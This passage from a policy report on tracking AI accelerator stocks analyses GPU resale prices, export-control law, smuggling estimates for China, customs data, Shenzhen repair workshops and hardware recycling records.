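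Barkr sells valuations of loan collateral, with a warranty backed by the insurer Munich Re, so it benefits if lenders believe that GPUs hold their value. It contrasts the record high in its resale price index with H100 rents 60–70% below their 2024 peak, and concludes that resale prices and rents no longer move together. But contract rents in SemiAnalysis's survey rose along with resale prices between October 2025 and March 2026.

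### What prices reveal

A sudden local price increase usually means scarcity. In June 2026, after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze, five-year-old A100 servers in China tripled in price to as much as $82,000. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, adds that buyers were repurposing gaming GPUs. At those prices, Chinese owners had a strong reason to keep old A100s running or sell them to someone who would, so few were probably scrapped.

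Prices also help predict whether owners will sell. At October 2026 rents, an H100 that is rented continuously earns about $20,500 a year after running costs. A used H100 sells for $22,000 to $27,000, or 13 to 16 months of that income, so owners have little reason to sell unless they expect rents to collapse, need the power for newer chips or have a loan to repay.

Prices can't show how many chips people sell. Prices, and therefore Barkr's index, would rise if more buyers arrived and sales grew, but also if owners held on to their chips and sales fell.

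No reliable figure exists for how many used accelerators are sold, worldwide or in any one country. Standard Mobile Company values the GPUs displaced by AI upgrades in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion but gives no method. That would be 0.9 to 1.5 million chips at the company's A100 prices, or 140,000 at $30,000 per H100.

Other large figures don't isolate sales of used accelerators. Nodestream's estimate of $25–40 billion a year covers all AI infrastructure spending outside the biggest cloud companies, most of it presumably on new equipment. The company also says its trading desk has closed $330 million in hardware deals, but it doesn't separate used from new or give the number of GPUs.

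### The records a sale leaves

A careful sale leaves many records, but they are spread among several companies. Except for the warranty periods, the periods in the table are rough estimates based on ordinary business practice.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | How long it probably lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset register | First owner | Serial numbers and removal date | Several years after removal |
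| Data-wiping certificate | First owner and ITAD firm | Disks erased or destroyed, perhaps the server's serial number | Several years |
| Test results | Dealer or marketplace | Condition of each GPU, often by serial number | At least until the warranty ends |
| Contract and invoice | Seller, buyer and any broker | Model, quantity, price and sometimes serial numbers | Several years, under tax law |
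| Identity and payment checks | Marketplace and banks | The companies behind the sale | Often about five years |
| Shipping documents | Sender, carrier and recipient | Addresses, dates, weight and number of crates | A few years |
| New asset register | Second owner | Serial numbers and installation date | While the server is in use, and perhaps longer |

Nodestream says it checks the origin of hardware down to serial numbers and screens buyers and sellers for export-control problems. Its announcement doesn't specify how long Nodestream keeps the results. A private sale on eBay or through an informal broker may leave no record beyond a payment and a shipping label.

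Warranties give dealers a reason to keep track of which servers they sold. ServerMonkey, a reseller, covers most of its servers for a year, and Alta Technologies covers most listings for 90 days, according to IntuitionLabs. Neither company's warranty transfers to the next buyer, so the dealer may never learn that its customer has resold the server.

When dealers split servers and mix their stock, it is easy to lose track of who first owned each GPU. Suppose a dealer buys 100 servers from each of three cloud companies, removes the baseboards and sells the 2,400 GPUs in mixed lots of 80. The cloud companies' registers may identify each server by the number on its case, which the dealer has separated from the GPUs. An invoice for "80 used H100s" doesn't show which company they came from. If the buyer later resells half of them, the next invoice names only that buyer as the seller.

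Gaps in the records also accumulate over repeated sales. If each sale has an 80% chance of preserving the list of serial numbers, only about half of the chips will have a complete record after three sales. Someone with access to a working board could still read its serial number and ask the manufacturer to look up the original shipment, but that would identify only the first customer, often a server builder.

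## How accelerators cross borders after first sale

Customs data rarely identify accelerators, and smugglers try to keep their shipments out of the data altogether. These gaps make foreign sales hard to trace, although they should be easier to trace than domestic ones because every legal shipment abroad goes through customs.

In a lawful re-export, an owner sells used chips to a foreign buyer and obtains any license the sale requires. The earlier example of 300 chips sold from Norway to Brazil could be one. Diversion is a shipment that the export authorization doesn't allow. Typically, a company buys new servers for use in a permitted country and sends them somewhere else. Chips also cross borders when a company moves its own servers, for example from a full data center in Singapore to a new one in Malaysia. Such a move produces no sales invoice and wouldn't change an ownership database like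 Epoch AI's.

Diverted servers may never be switched on in the country that first imported them. If so, they count in the stock equation as deliveries (D) in the country where owners switch them on, and the first country's number in service should exclude them. Entering them as used imports would treat new chips as if they were several years old.

### How American law follows a chip

Most advanced accelerators are made in Taiwan, but US export rules cover them because their production depends on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces these rules. The rules define controlled chips mainly by performance, so exporting a five-year-old A100 that has been resold twice requires the same permission as exporting a new one.

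Avellar and Grunewald quote the official principle that "the law follows the goods". A foreign broker can therefore break American law by reselling an H100, even if it has never dealt with an American company. Nvidia and the server builder aren't liable for that resale unless they knew that the reseller intended to divert the chip. A seller must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, and can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding information. BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but a criminal case requires the US Justice Department to bring charges and get the suspect extradited.

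Other governments don't necessarily enforce these rules. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), Singapore's position is that it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but does prosecute fraud under its own laws. Selling the controlled chips is legal within China, according to Epoch AI, so Chinese dealers can advertise them openly. This gives researchers some evidence of the market's size.

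Since 19 November 2026, an interim American rule has required a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, or to transfer them within those countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The sale from Norway to Brazil would now need a license if the chips were H100s. Sales to qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but the seller must report them. If sellers comply, BIS will receive records of many second-hand sales that previously needed no license.

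The rule also covers some changes of use. An owner needs a license to supply or transfer chips it knows will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The requirement can apply to a later owner who had no part in the original sale. BIS (2026) says it is meant to prevent companies from using foreign data centers to get around the limits on shipments.

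Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Some that don't get one may sell their servers or move them abroad, so cross-border shipments of used accelerators could increase in early 2027.

### Legal shipments to China in 2026

The United States has required a license to send A100s and H100s to China since October 2022, and the same controls apply to the H200. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing H200 applications individually, subject to security conditions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The government has reportedly approved sales of only H200s to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

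James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the Chinese government also limits imports, issuing licenses case by case. The United States is thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them must stay outside the mainland. Ten such allowances would total up to a million chips, so treating American license totals as Chinese imports could greatly overstate China's stock.

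In mid-July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. In November it said it had stopped these shipments and had no current plans to resume them. According to AsiaOne, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

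The reported 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Earlier sales can't explain the difference if very few chips had arrived by mid-July. The Hong Kong figure may be too high, or it may include chips that Nvidia hadn't recorded as licensed sales to China. Until someone explains the discrepancy, an estimate of China's existing stock should list those chips separately.

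American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse has arrived in China under American rules but not under the mainland's import rules. The two governments could therefore count it in different totals, even if both report accurately.

The licensed route also creates extra trade records. Eligible chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff, and then go to China. One H200 could appear in Taiwan's exports, US imports and exports, Hong Kong's imports and mainland China's imports. Adding up US imports without subtracting exports would count chips that were never used in the United States.

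### Evidence on the share of used chips

The large documented smuggling cases mostly involve new hardware. Epoch AI lists allegations covering about 157,000 chips. Two cases account for 130,000 of these, and at least half the chips in each were B200s, which had been on sale for about a year or less.

A smaller case shows how a first buyer can divert new servers. Hao Global agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for around $160 million, according to The Wire China. Lenovo says this was a domestic American sale to a customer that falsified its identity and paperwork, and the court documents don't implicate Lenovo in the scheme. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of Hao Global's chips as having reached China, so the size of an order can greatly overstate the number smuggled.

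A100s account for 466 of the chips on Epoch AI's list, or 0.3%, and are the only model on it old enough to have come from retired fleets in large numbers. But the list probably misses many used chips. Investigators can often start with a manufacturer's records of new servers, whereas a used server may have changed hands several times since its maker last had information about it.

Used chips have a market in China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* describes a "surge" in A100s and H100s that companies take out of old systems and rebuild into servers for inference, but it gives no quantities. Many of the A100s may have been in China since before the 2022 export controls, in which case they didn't cross a border when they were resold.

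Used chips probably made up no more than about a third of the AI chips smuggled in 2024. This rough limit comes from estimates of which models were smuggled. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, assumed that about a third were A100s and the rest were Hoppers, while Epoch AI assumed that about a sixth were A100s. Few Hoppers were old enough for owners to retire in 2024, so the limit holds even if every smuggled A100 was used. Because A100s are slower, they would account for only 6–14% of the smuggled computing power. The used share could rise later this decade, when companies start to retire H100s in large numbers.

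### Epoch AI's smuggling estimate

In April 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of the chips that smugglers physically moved into China through 2025. The estimate starts with allegations from indictments and news investigations.

| Alleged diversion | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |
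| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Epoch AI rounds the total to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, then adjusts for allegations that may be false or exaggerated. The Super Micro indictment concerns $2.5 billion of servers but explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China, so Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion were diverted. For Megaspeed, it uses a range of zero to 50,000 chips. It also applies a general discount, with a median of 80%, for the accuracy of reporting.

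The next step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of diverted chips that ever comes to light. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A simplified version of the calculation, using the middle of each range for the two large cases, is

(106,000 + 56,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

Epoch AI's full simulation has a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the simplified version produces nearly the same spread:

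| Assumed detection rate | Smuggled through 2025, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 260,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Nobody has measured what share of smuggled AI chips is detected. Epoch AI's main text puts it between 10% and 80%, but one of its notes gives an upper limit of 60%. Epoch AI argues for a fairly high rate because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Two things suggest a lower rate. CNAS estimates that the profits from just three reported cases were more than double BIS's annual enforcement budget, and cases take time to emerge. In November 2026, authorities charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight GPUs each, these would hold about 7,300 chips, though some may already be on Epoch AI's list.

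A second estimate uses evidence from sellers inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells, then adjusts for smuggled chips that bypass this market. Newspapers found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, with deals ranging from a few dozen chips to 2,000. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers that year, with annual sales of 204 to 12,000 chips each, and estimates that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers. With values from the middle of the first two ranges on a logarithmic scale, the result is

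75 sellers × 1,600 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips in 2024

The real model has a higher average because a few very large sellers can make up most of the total. For 2025, it widens the range to between 20 and 200 sellers. It also allows larger sales between April and July, when the United States restricted the H20 and, according to the *Financial Times*, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips into China. For both years combined, its median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

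A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so the two calculations estimate the same quantity. Epoch AI therefore averages them instead of adding them, and gets a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI gives more weight to the lower estimate, but the combined median is close to the higher one because Epoch AI averages the individual simulation results before taking the median, and a few very large values pull the averages up.

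Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the evidence on sellers. Those five involve few chips, but the $1 billion of chips that the *Financial Times* reported may overlap with the much larger Super Micro case. The published interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

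### Comparing the three main estimates

Epoch AI's total is higher than those of CNAS and ChinaTalk, but all three intervals overlap.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 140,000, from CNAS | 169,000 |
| The same in H100e | 103,000, as converted by Epoch AI | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| Smuggled in 2025, H100e | No estimate | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total through 2025, H100e | No estimate | 452,000 | 660,000 |
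| 90% interval for the total | No estimate | 194,000–1.3 million | 290,000–1.6 million |

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) models two routes. Shell companies buy small batches from resellers in other countries, while front companies that are set up as cloud providers buy large volumes and send some of the chips on. The paper estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. As a rough check, the researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable, and two dealers could easily advertise the same servers.

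ChinaTalk added its own simulated figure for 2025 to CNAS's figure for 2024. It counted all 140,000 of CNAS's chips as H100s, although CNAS assumed that many were A100s. With Epoch AI's conversion, ChinaTalk's total would fall from 452,000 to about 415,000 H100 equivalents. Most of Epoch AI's higher total comes from 2025, for which it assumed that about half the smuggled chips were Blackwells.

The rough agreement between the three estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because they share many inputs. Epoch AI took its assumptions about sales per dealer and the range for the number of dealers in 2024 from CNAS's model. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e in response to news of the Super Micro charges, and the same case makes up half of Epoch AI's known allegations. If the indictment overstates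 the number of chips, both estimates would be too high.

Of the estimates, Epoch AI's diversion calculation depends least on CNAS's model because it starts with individual cases. Its wide interval is more useful than its median for a national count. The interval is 1.3 million H100e wide, which is more than all the computing power Epoch AI estimates China had acquired legally or produced itself.

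### Megaspeed's imports and inventory

Megaspeed's cloud customers have included the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Thairath Online. American rules at the time allowed such rentals as long as the chips stayed outside China. Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, AsiaOne reports.

Malaysian and Indonesian customs data for 2023 to November 2025 show imports of at least 136,000 GPUs worth $4.6 billion. That is about $34,000 per GPU, a plausible price if it includes a share of the server, so the count and the value are consistent. The 50,000 GPUs missing from Nvidia's catalog of the company's sites are 37% of the imports.

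The explanations for this gap in the earlier table depend on both counts being correct and covering the same equipment, which may not be the case. If Megaspeed imported servers into Malaysia and later moved them to Indonesia, the two countries' import records would count them twice. Servers that arrived after Nvidia visited a site would appear in only one of the counts. There is some evidence that chips were in storage. Senator Cotton's office wrote in an October 2025 letter that US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center, though it treated this as suspicious. Megaspeed could also have sold some chips lawfully to another company in the region.

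Fifty thousand GPUs would fill about 6,250 eight-GPU servers or 700 Blackwell racks, so a few late deliveries or spares wouldn't account for them.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). It also says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). By December 2025, Nvidia had said it had found no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware.

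The US government has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it in person, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. In November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a license to sell them any item covered by American export rules. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the order cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't state that any took place.

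A credible census of Megaspeed's GPUs would have a large effect on estimates of China's stock. If all 50,000 were shown to be outside China, the simplified diversion estimate would fall from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100e. If all of them had gone to China, it would rise to about 790,000. Either change is larger than the 111,000 H100e in question because the estimate divides known cases by the detection rate, which assumes that each known case represents several unknown ones.

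### What trade data can show

When goods are shipped between two countries, customs offices in both normally record the shipment, so analysts can look for goods that appear in only one country's records. Juniewicz found $3.2 billion of servers from Malaysia in China's import records for 2024 and 2025 that were missing from Malaysia's export records. Smuggling could produce this pattern, because a company that breaks export rules has a reason to hide or mislabel a shipment when it leaves Malaysia, but less reason to do so when it arrives in China, which doesn't enforce American controls.

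Such gaps also arise without smuggling. In *Quality Assessment of Trade Data in Malaysia*, Ali, Johari and Alias (2019) compared Malaysia's trade figures with those of China, Singapore and Japan in 20 sectors from 1987 to 2016 and found "alarming" discrepancies, long before AI chip smuggling began. The server gap would be stronger evidence of smuggling if it had opened only after the United States tightened its controls in October 2023 and if similar products showed no such change.

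Even if smuggling explains the whole gap, the data don't show how many accelerators crossed the border. The earlier figure of 90,000 chips assumes that every machine was an AI server, and would be much lower if many were ordinary servers. Even with that assumption, it is about a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips.

Customs codes are the main difficulty in tracking used accelerators across borders. Countries share a six-digit system for classifying goods, in which heading 8471 covers nearly all computers, from laptops to racks of Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. A GPU board shipped separately may be classified as a computer part. The shared codes don't identify the chip model or separate used computers from new ones, although they have separate categories for worn clothing and used tires.

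Value per kilogram in customs data can help identify new AI servers. An eight-GPU H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so at the median asking price of $324,000 it costs about $2,500 per kilogram, compared with about $330 per kilogram for an ordinary new server that costs $10,000 and weighs 30 kilograms. Used accelerators are much harder to find this way. At Cao and colleagues' prices, the GPUs in a used A100 server are worth between $15,000 and $46,000 in total, or about $120 to $380 per kilogram of server, so the machine would look like an ordinary new server.

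Import totals also don't show where chips end up. Malaysia imported $2.74 billion of GPUs in April 2025, according to Taiwanese data cited in TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Its imports from January through April totaled $6.45 billion, more than in all of 2024. The surge led to suspicions that Malaysia was passing chips on to China, but companies were also building large data centers in Malaysia. Analysts can use these totals to estimate deliveries to Malaysia, but they need other evidence to estimate how many of the chips have left.

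Records of individual shipments are more informative because they sometimes include a product description. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, or roughly the price of one H100 server. At $35,000 per GPU, the total is about 380 chips, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume because it could count only chips explicitly named in the documents.

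Records inside the receiving country can identify hardware missing from customs data. Chinese tax invoices show that Sharetronic obtained 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers and sold them all to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. At eight GPUs per server, that would be about 2,500 chips. The invoices give the Super Micro server model but don't show where the machines came from or when they entered China. C4ADS also found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. Adding these chips to a smuggling estimate could count them twice, since the same servers may have appeared earlier in a dealer's stock or a diversion case.

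## Repair, salvage and scrapping of failed boards

Most accelerators that dealers and smugglers handle still work. But a broken one can also be worth thousands of dollars, so its owner may try to have it repaired or sell it for parts before paying someone to shred it.

### From a fault to the shredder

Technicians first check whether the board itself is faulty. They reset it, push it back into its socket, reload its software and try it in another server. These steps often fix the problem, as they did for most incidents in Cao and colleagues' V100 cluster.

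If a board keeps failing and is under warranty, the owner can return it and Nvidia usually replaces it, according to a July 2025 Reuters investigation published by BNN Bloomberg as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*. Nvidia may then repair the broken board for another customer, strip it for parts or scrap it. There are no good public figures on how often each happens. If the board goes abroad and a replacement comes back, the country still has the same number of accelerators, but a government's list of serial numbers would be out of date.

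The owner of a failed board with no warranty can try an independent workshop. On an A100 or H100, the processor and its memory stacks share one package, which is soldered to the board alongside power components and connectors. A workshop can replace a burnt power component or a bent connector, but faults inside the package are much harder to fix.

Workshops can also build one working accelerator out of two broken ones. Suppose ten accelerators fail, of which six have a dead package on an undamaged board and four have a good package on a damaged board. Moving the four good packages onto four of the undamaged boards would recover four working accelerators. The numbers printed on those four boards would no longer identify the processors they carry.

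A chip is unrecoverable once its package has an irreparable fault or the chip is cracked or shredded. Until then it can return to service, even if its owner has recorded it as failed, written off or scrapped. "Failed" means that the board did not pass a technician's test. "Written off" is an accounting entry that can apply to a working board. "Scrapped" usually means that the owner sent the board to a recycler, who may resell it.

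Counts of scrapped boards can differ widely between records. Suppose a cloud company clears a hall of 500 boards, 100 of which have failed. Its accountants write off all 500, and its asset register lists them all as scrapped once the recycler has collected them. The recycler sells the 400 working boards, repairs 40 of the failed ones and shreds the other 60. The existing stock has fallen by 60, but an analyst might subtract 60, 100 or 500, depending on which records were available.

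### The Shenzhen repair firms

Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, so owners there depend on independent workshops. Two of these firms in Shenzhen told Reuters that around a dozen companies do this work. Both mostly fix H100s, along with A100s and various other chips.

One firm had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. Its owners then set up a separate company, which repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for each. The other firm switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025. It can handle up to 200 a month and charges about 10% of a GPU's original price, or roughly $1,250 for an A100 that cost $12,500. The services include software tests, fan repairs, and finding and fixing faults in memory and circuit boards.

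The larger firm's advertising shows a test room with space for 256 servers, where staff simulate a customer's data center to check repaired GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, the room could hold 2,048 GPUs, about as many as the firm repairs in four months. Reuters doesn't report how many servers are there. If the room were full of working H100s, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit, in less than six days. A government that declared its data centers but not its repair workshops could therefore omit a significant amount of computing power.

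Repairing a failed H100 appears to make economic sense, although an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without the company's support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". A used H100 module sells for $22,000 to $27,000, so even at the larger firm's top price, a repair is worth attempting if it has more than about a 13% chance of success. This assumes that the customer pays whether or not the repair works and that the broken board is worth nothing.

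The same calculation rules out a $1,400 repair on a cheap chip such as the V100, which costs $60 to replace. A 40-gigabyte A100, at $1,900 in March 2026, was worth a $1,400 repair only if the chance of success was at least 74%. But in China in June 2026, A100 servers sold for up to about $10,000 per GPU, and at that price nearly any plausible repair was worth trying. The share of failed chips that are lost for good therefore depends on the market as well as on the faults, and is probably lower in a country that can't easily buy replacements.

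### What the number of repairs can reveal

The twelve firms would repair about 29,000 chips a year if all matched the smaller of the two (12 firms × 200 chips a month × 12 months), and 72,000 if all matched the larger (12 × 500 × 12).

This estimate is extrapolated from two firms that together make at most 8,400 repairs a year. Both monthly figures are upper limits and may be well above the usual volume. The number of competitors also comes from these two firms, and the other ten could be much smaller. The estimate could also be too low, because large owners may have their own repair teams and more workshops may have opened since July 2025.

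Repairs would give the size of the stock if analysts knew how often chips needed repair:

chips in use = repairs per year ÷ share of chips sent for repair each year

Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. If that is the average interval, owners send 20–50% of their chips for repair each year. For comparison, Meta's two training jobs had three to nine GPU and memory interruptions per 100 GPUs each year.

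| Share sent for repair each year | Chips in use, with 29,000 repairs a year | Chips in use, with 72,000 repairs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 580,000 | 1,440,000 |
| 9% | 320,000 | 800,000 |
| 20% | 140,000 | 360,000 |
| 50% | 58,000 | 140,000 |

The largest result is 25 times the smallest, so repair volume is a poor way to estimate the stock. The high repair rates are also doubtful, because repairers in Shenzhen see only the GPUs that break and are therefore likely to underestimate how long GPUs last.

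Nor can the volume alone give the rate of permanent loss. In the stock equation, permanent losses are

F = N × q × (1 − y)

where N is the number of chips, q is the share with a serious hardware fault during the year, and y is the share of those that someone manages to repair. If 5% of chips break and workshops restore 70% of them, the permanent loss is 1.5% a year. If they restore only 20%, it is 4%. Reuters gives no success rate, and "repairs up to 500" could refer to boards received or boards fixed. Some boards may also be counted twice because they broke again.

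The workshops provide good evidence that the chips exist and of where they are. An H100 being repaired in Shenzhen was probably smuggled, whereas an A100 may have arrived legally before the 2022 export controls. A log of serial numbers would show how many different boards a workshop had handled and how soon repaired ones came back, which is much closer to a failure rate than a monthly total of repairs.

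### Recyclers and certificates of destruction

When repair isn't worthwhile, the owner or an ITAD firm sends the board to a recycler. The recycler may remove parts it can resell, such as heat sinks and power components, and then shreds the rest to recover copper, gold and other metals. The metal is worth far less than a working accelerator, so a recycler that can test boards has a strong reason to look for working ones before shredding.

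*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) finds that some data-center operators destroy hardware to protect data. Data protection is a good reason to shred disks but a weak one to destroy accelerators, whose memory loses its contents when the power is off. A company may still find it simpler to have everything in the server destroyed than to decide part by part.

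Figures on reuse and destruction rarely separate accelerators from other equipment. Schön and colleagues cite one stakeholder in the European Union that says 81% of collected servers, by mass, are reused or recycled. A chip count would need to separate reuse from recycling, which destroys the accelerator, but this figure combines them. It also leaves out uncollected servers. Because metal casing and power supplies make up much of a server's weight, a recycler could reach 81% whether it resold or shredded all its GPUs.

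A certificate of destruction is a signed statement by the firm that did the work. It usually gives the customer, date, place and method, and either lists the items or gives their total weight. The list often covers only the disks, because they hold the data that customers worry about and data-protection rules cover. A company could therefore have a valid certificate for a server whose eight GPUs are still in use elsewhere.

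A certificate that gives only weight is even less useful. An H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 1,300 kilograms of scrap could be ten complete servers with 80 accelerators, or a few more servers from which a dealer had already removed every GPU. To justify subtracting the accelerators from the national stock, the certificate would need to list each board's serial number and confirm that the processor package was still on the board when it was shredded. Even that certificate would not be independent evidence, because the owner pays the company that issues it.

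### Identifying discarded hardware from photographs

Recyclers could keep better records if a camera above the sorting line could identify each part. In *E-Waste-Bench*, Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (November 2026) tested how well AI models identify such parts. They collected 328,239 photographs of data-center hardware in 24 classes, mostly from refurbisher, auction and other websites. AI models labeled the training images, and people labeled a test set of nearly 10,000.

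The best model trained on these images identified the part correctly in 65% of the test photographs. Its accuracy was at least 86% for plug-in GPU cards but far lower for the two most important classes for counting AI chips. It was 11.6% for SXM modules, the type of accelerator board in most eight-GPU servers, and 2.3% for complete GPU servers.

The poor results probably come mostly from a shortage of examples. The models were trained on 604 images of SXM modules and 109 of GPU servers, compared with more than 11,000 of plug-in cards. Nine older public collections together contained only one photograph of an SXM module. Qwen3.5, a general model that Lobandi and colleagues used to label the training images, agreed with the human annotators on 31 of the 57 GPU servers in the test set (54%), so a small specialized model's low score doesn't mean that AI can't do the task.

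One model identified the hardware in 84.7% of catalog photographs but only 42.1% of marketplace and auction photographs, which show hardware leaving service. None of the photographs were taken in a recycling plant, where parts are dirtier and often in pieces. The annotators hardly agreed on which parts were damaged, so a photograph is a poor basis for deciding whether an accelerator still works.

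Reading the printed text was also difficult. Where annotators had typed an identifier, a text-recognition program captured it 35.3% of the time and Qwen3.5 captured it 41.3%. On the images that both had read, both missed it in 55.6% of cases. These identifiers were mostly model and part numbers. Lobandi and colleagues told annotators to leave out serial numbers, asset tags and barcode digits, so the study didn't test whether a camera can tell one H100 from another. An inspector with the board in hand could scan its barcode or, if it still powers on, read the serial number electronically.

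### From tonnes of waste to chips

In a 2024 paper in *Nature Computational Science*, Peng Wang, Ling-Yu Zhang and colleagues projected that generative AI would turn 1.2 to 5.0 million tonnes of hardware into waste from 2020 to 2030. The annual amount would rise from 2,600 tonnes in 2023 to between 400,000 and 2.5 million tonnes in 2030, according to *Generative AI is creating looming e-waste challenges* (2024), a summary from their institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

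The projection depends heavily on how long owners keep their servers. Lobandi and colleagues report that one extra year of server life would avoid 62% of the waste in the highest scenario. The effect is so large because installations grow fast. If every server has the same fixed life, an extra year delays all the waste by a year, which divides the total up to 2030 by the annual growth factor. Cutting the total to 38% therefore corresponds to growth of about 2.6-fold a year.

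By the same reasoning, three extra years would leave 0.38³, or 5.5%, of the 5.0 million tonnes, which is about 270,000 tonnes. Most of that reduction is waste that arrives after 2030 instead. A longer life prevents waste only if owners also buy fewer servers.

Assumptions about hardware life could be wrong by three years. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) assumes three years, while *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) assumes six for servers with Google's TPUs. The first paper cites the study of Titan by Ostrouchov and colleagues for its figure, but Titan's defective boards are a poor guide to other hardware. Six years is closer to the evidence from cloud companies.

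The tonnes don't convert directly into chips either. An eight-GPU server weighs about 16 kilograms per accelerator, so the projection would mean that owners discard between 74 million and 308 million accelerators by 2030. The upper figure is impossible at current growth. If companies bought 10 million accelerators before 2025 and 10 million in 2025, and purchases then grew 1.6-fold a year, the total bought by the end of 2030 would be only about 270 million, including those still running.

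Part of the explanation is that the projection covers more than accelerators. It includes storage and power systems, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Generative AI expansion could create up to five million tonnes of e-waste*. Green Career's *E-waste warning in AI explosion* reports that circuit boards make up 1.5 million tonnes and batteries 0.5 million in the highest scenario. Dividing the circuit-board figure by the weight of an accelerator wouldn't give the number of accelerators, because the figure includes every other board in the server. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, compiled data on 174 Nvidia workstation cards and found that their sources generally didn't give the cards' weights.

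### Waste shipments under the Basel Convention

Failed boards often cross borders, and those shipped as waste now require more paperwork under the Basel Convention. The treaty, which has 191 parties, controls international shipments of hazardous and certain other wastes. According to its secretariat, amendments that took effect on 1 January 2025 extended these controls to all electronic waste, under code A1181 for hazardous waste and Y49 for the rest. A circuit board can fall under either code, depending on what it contains.

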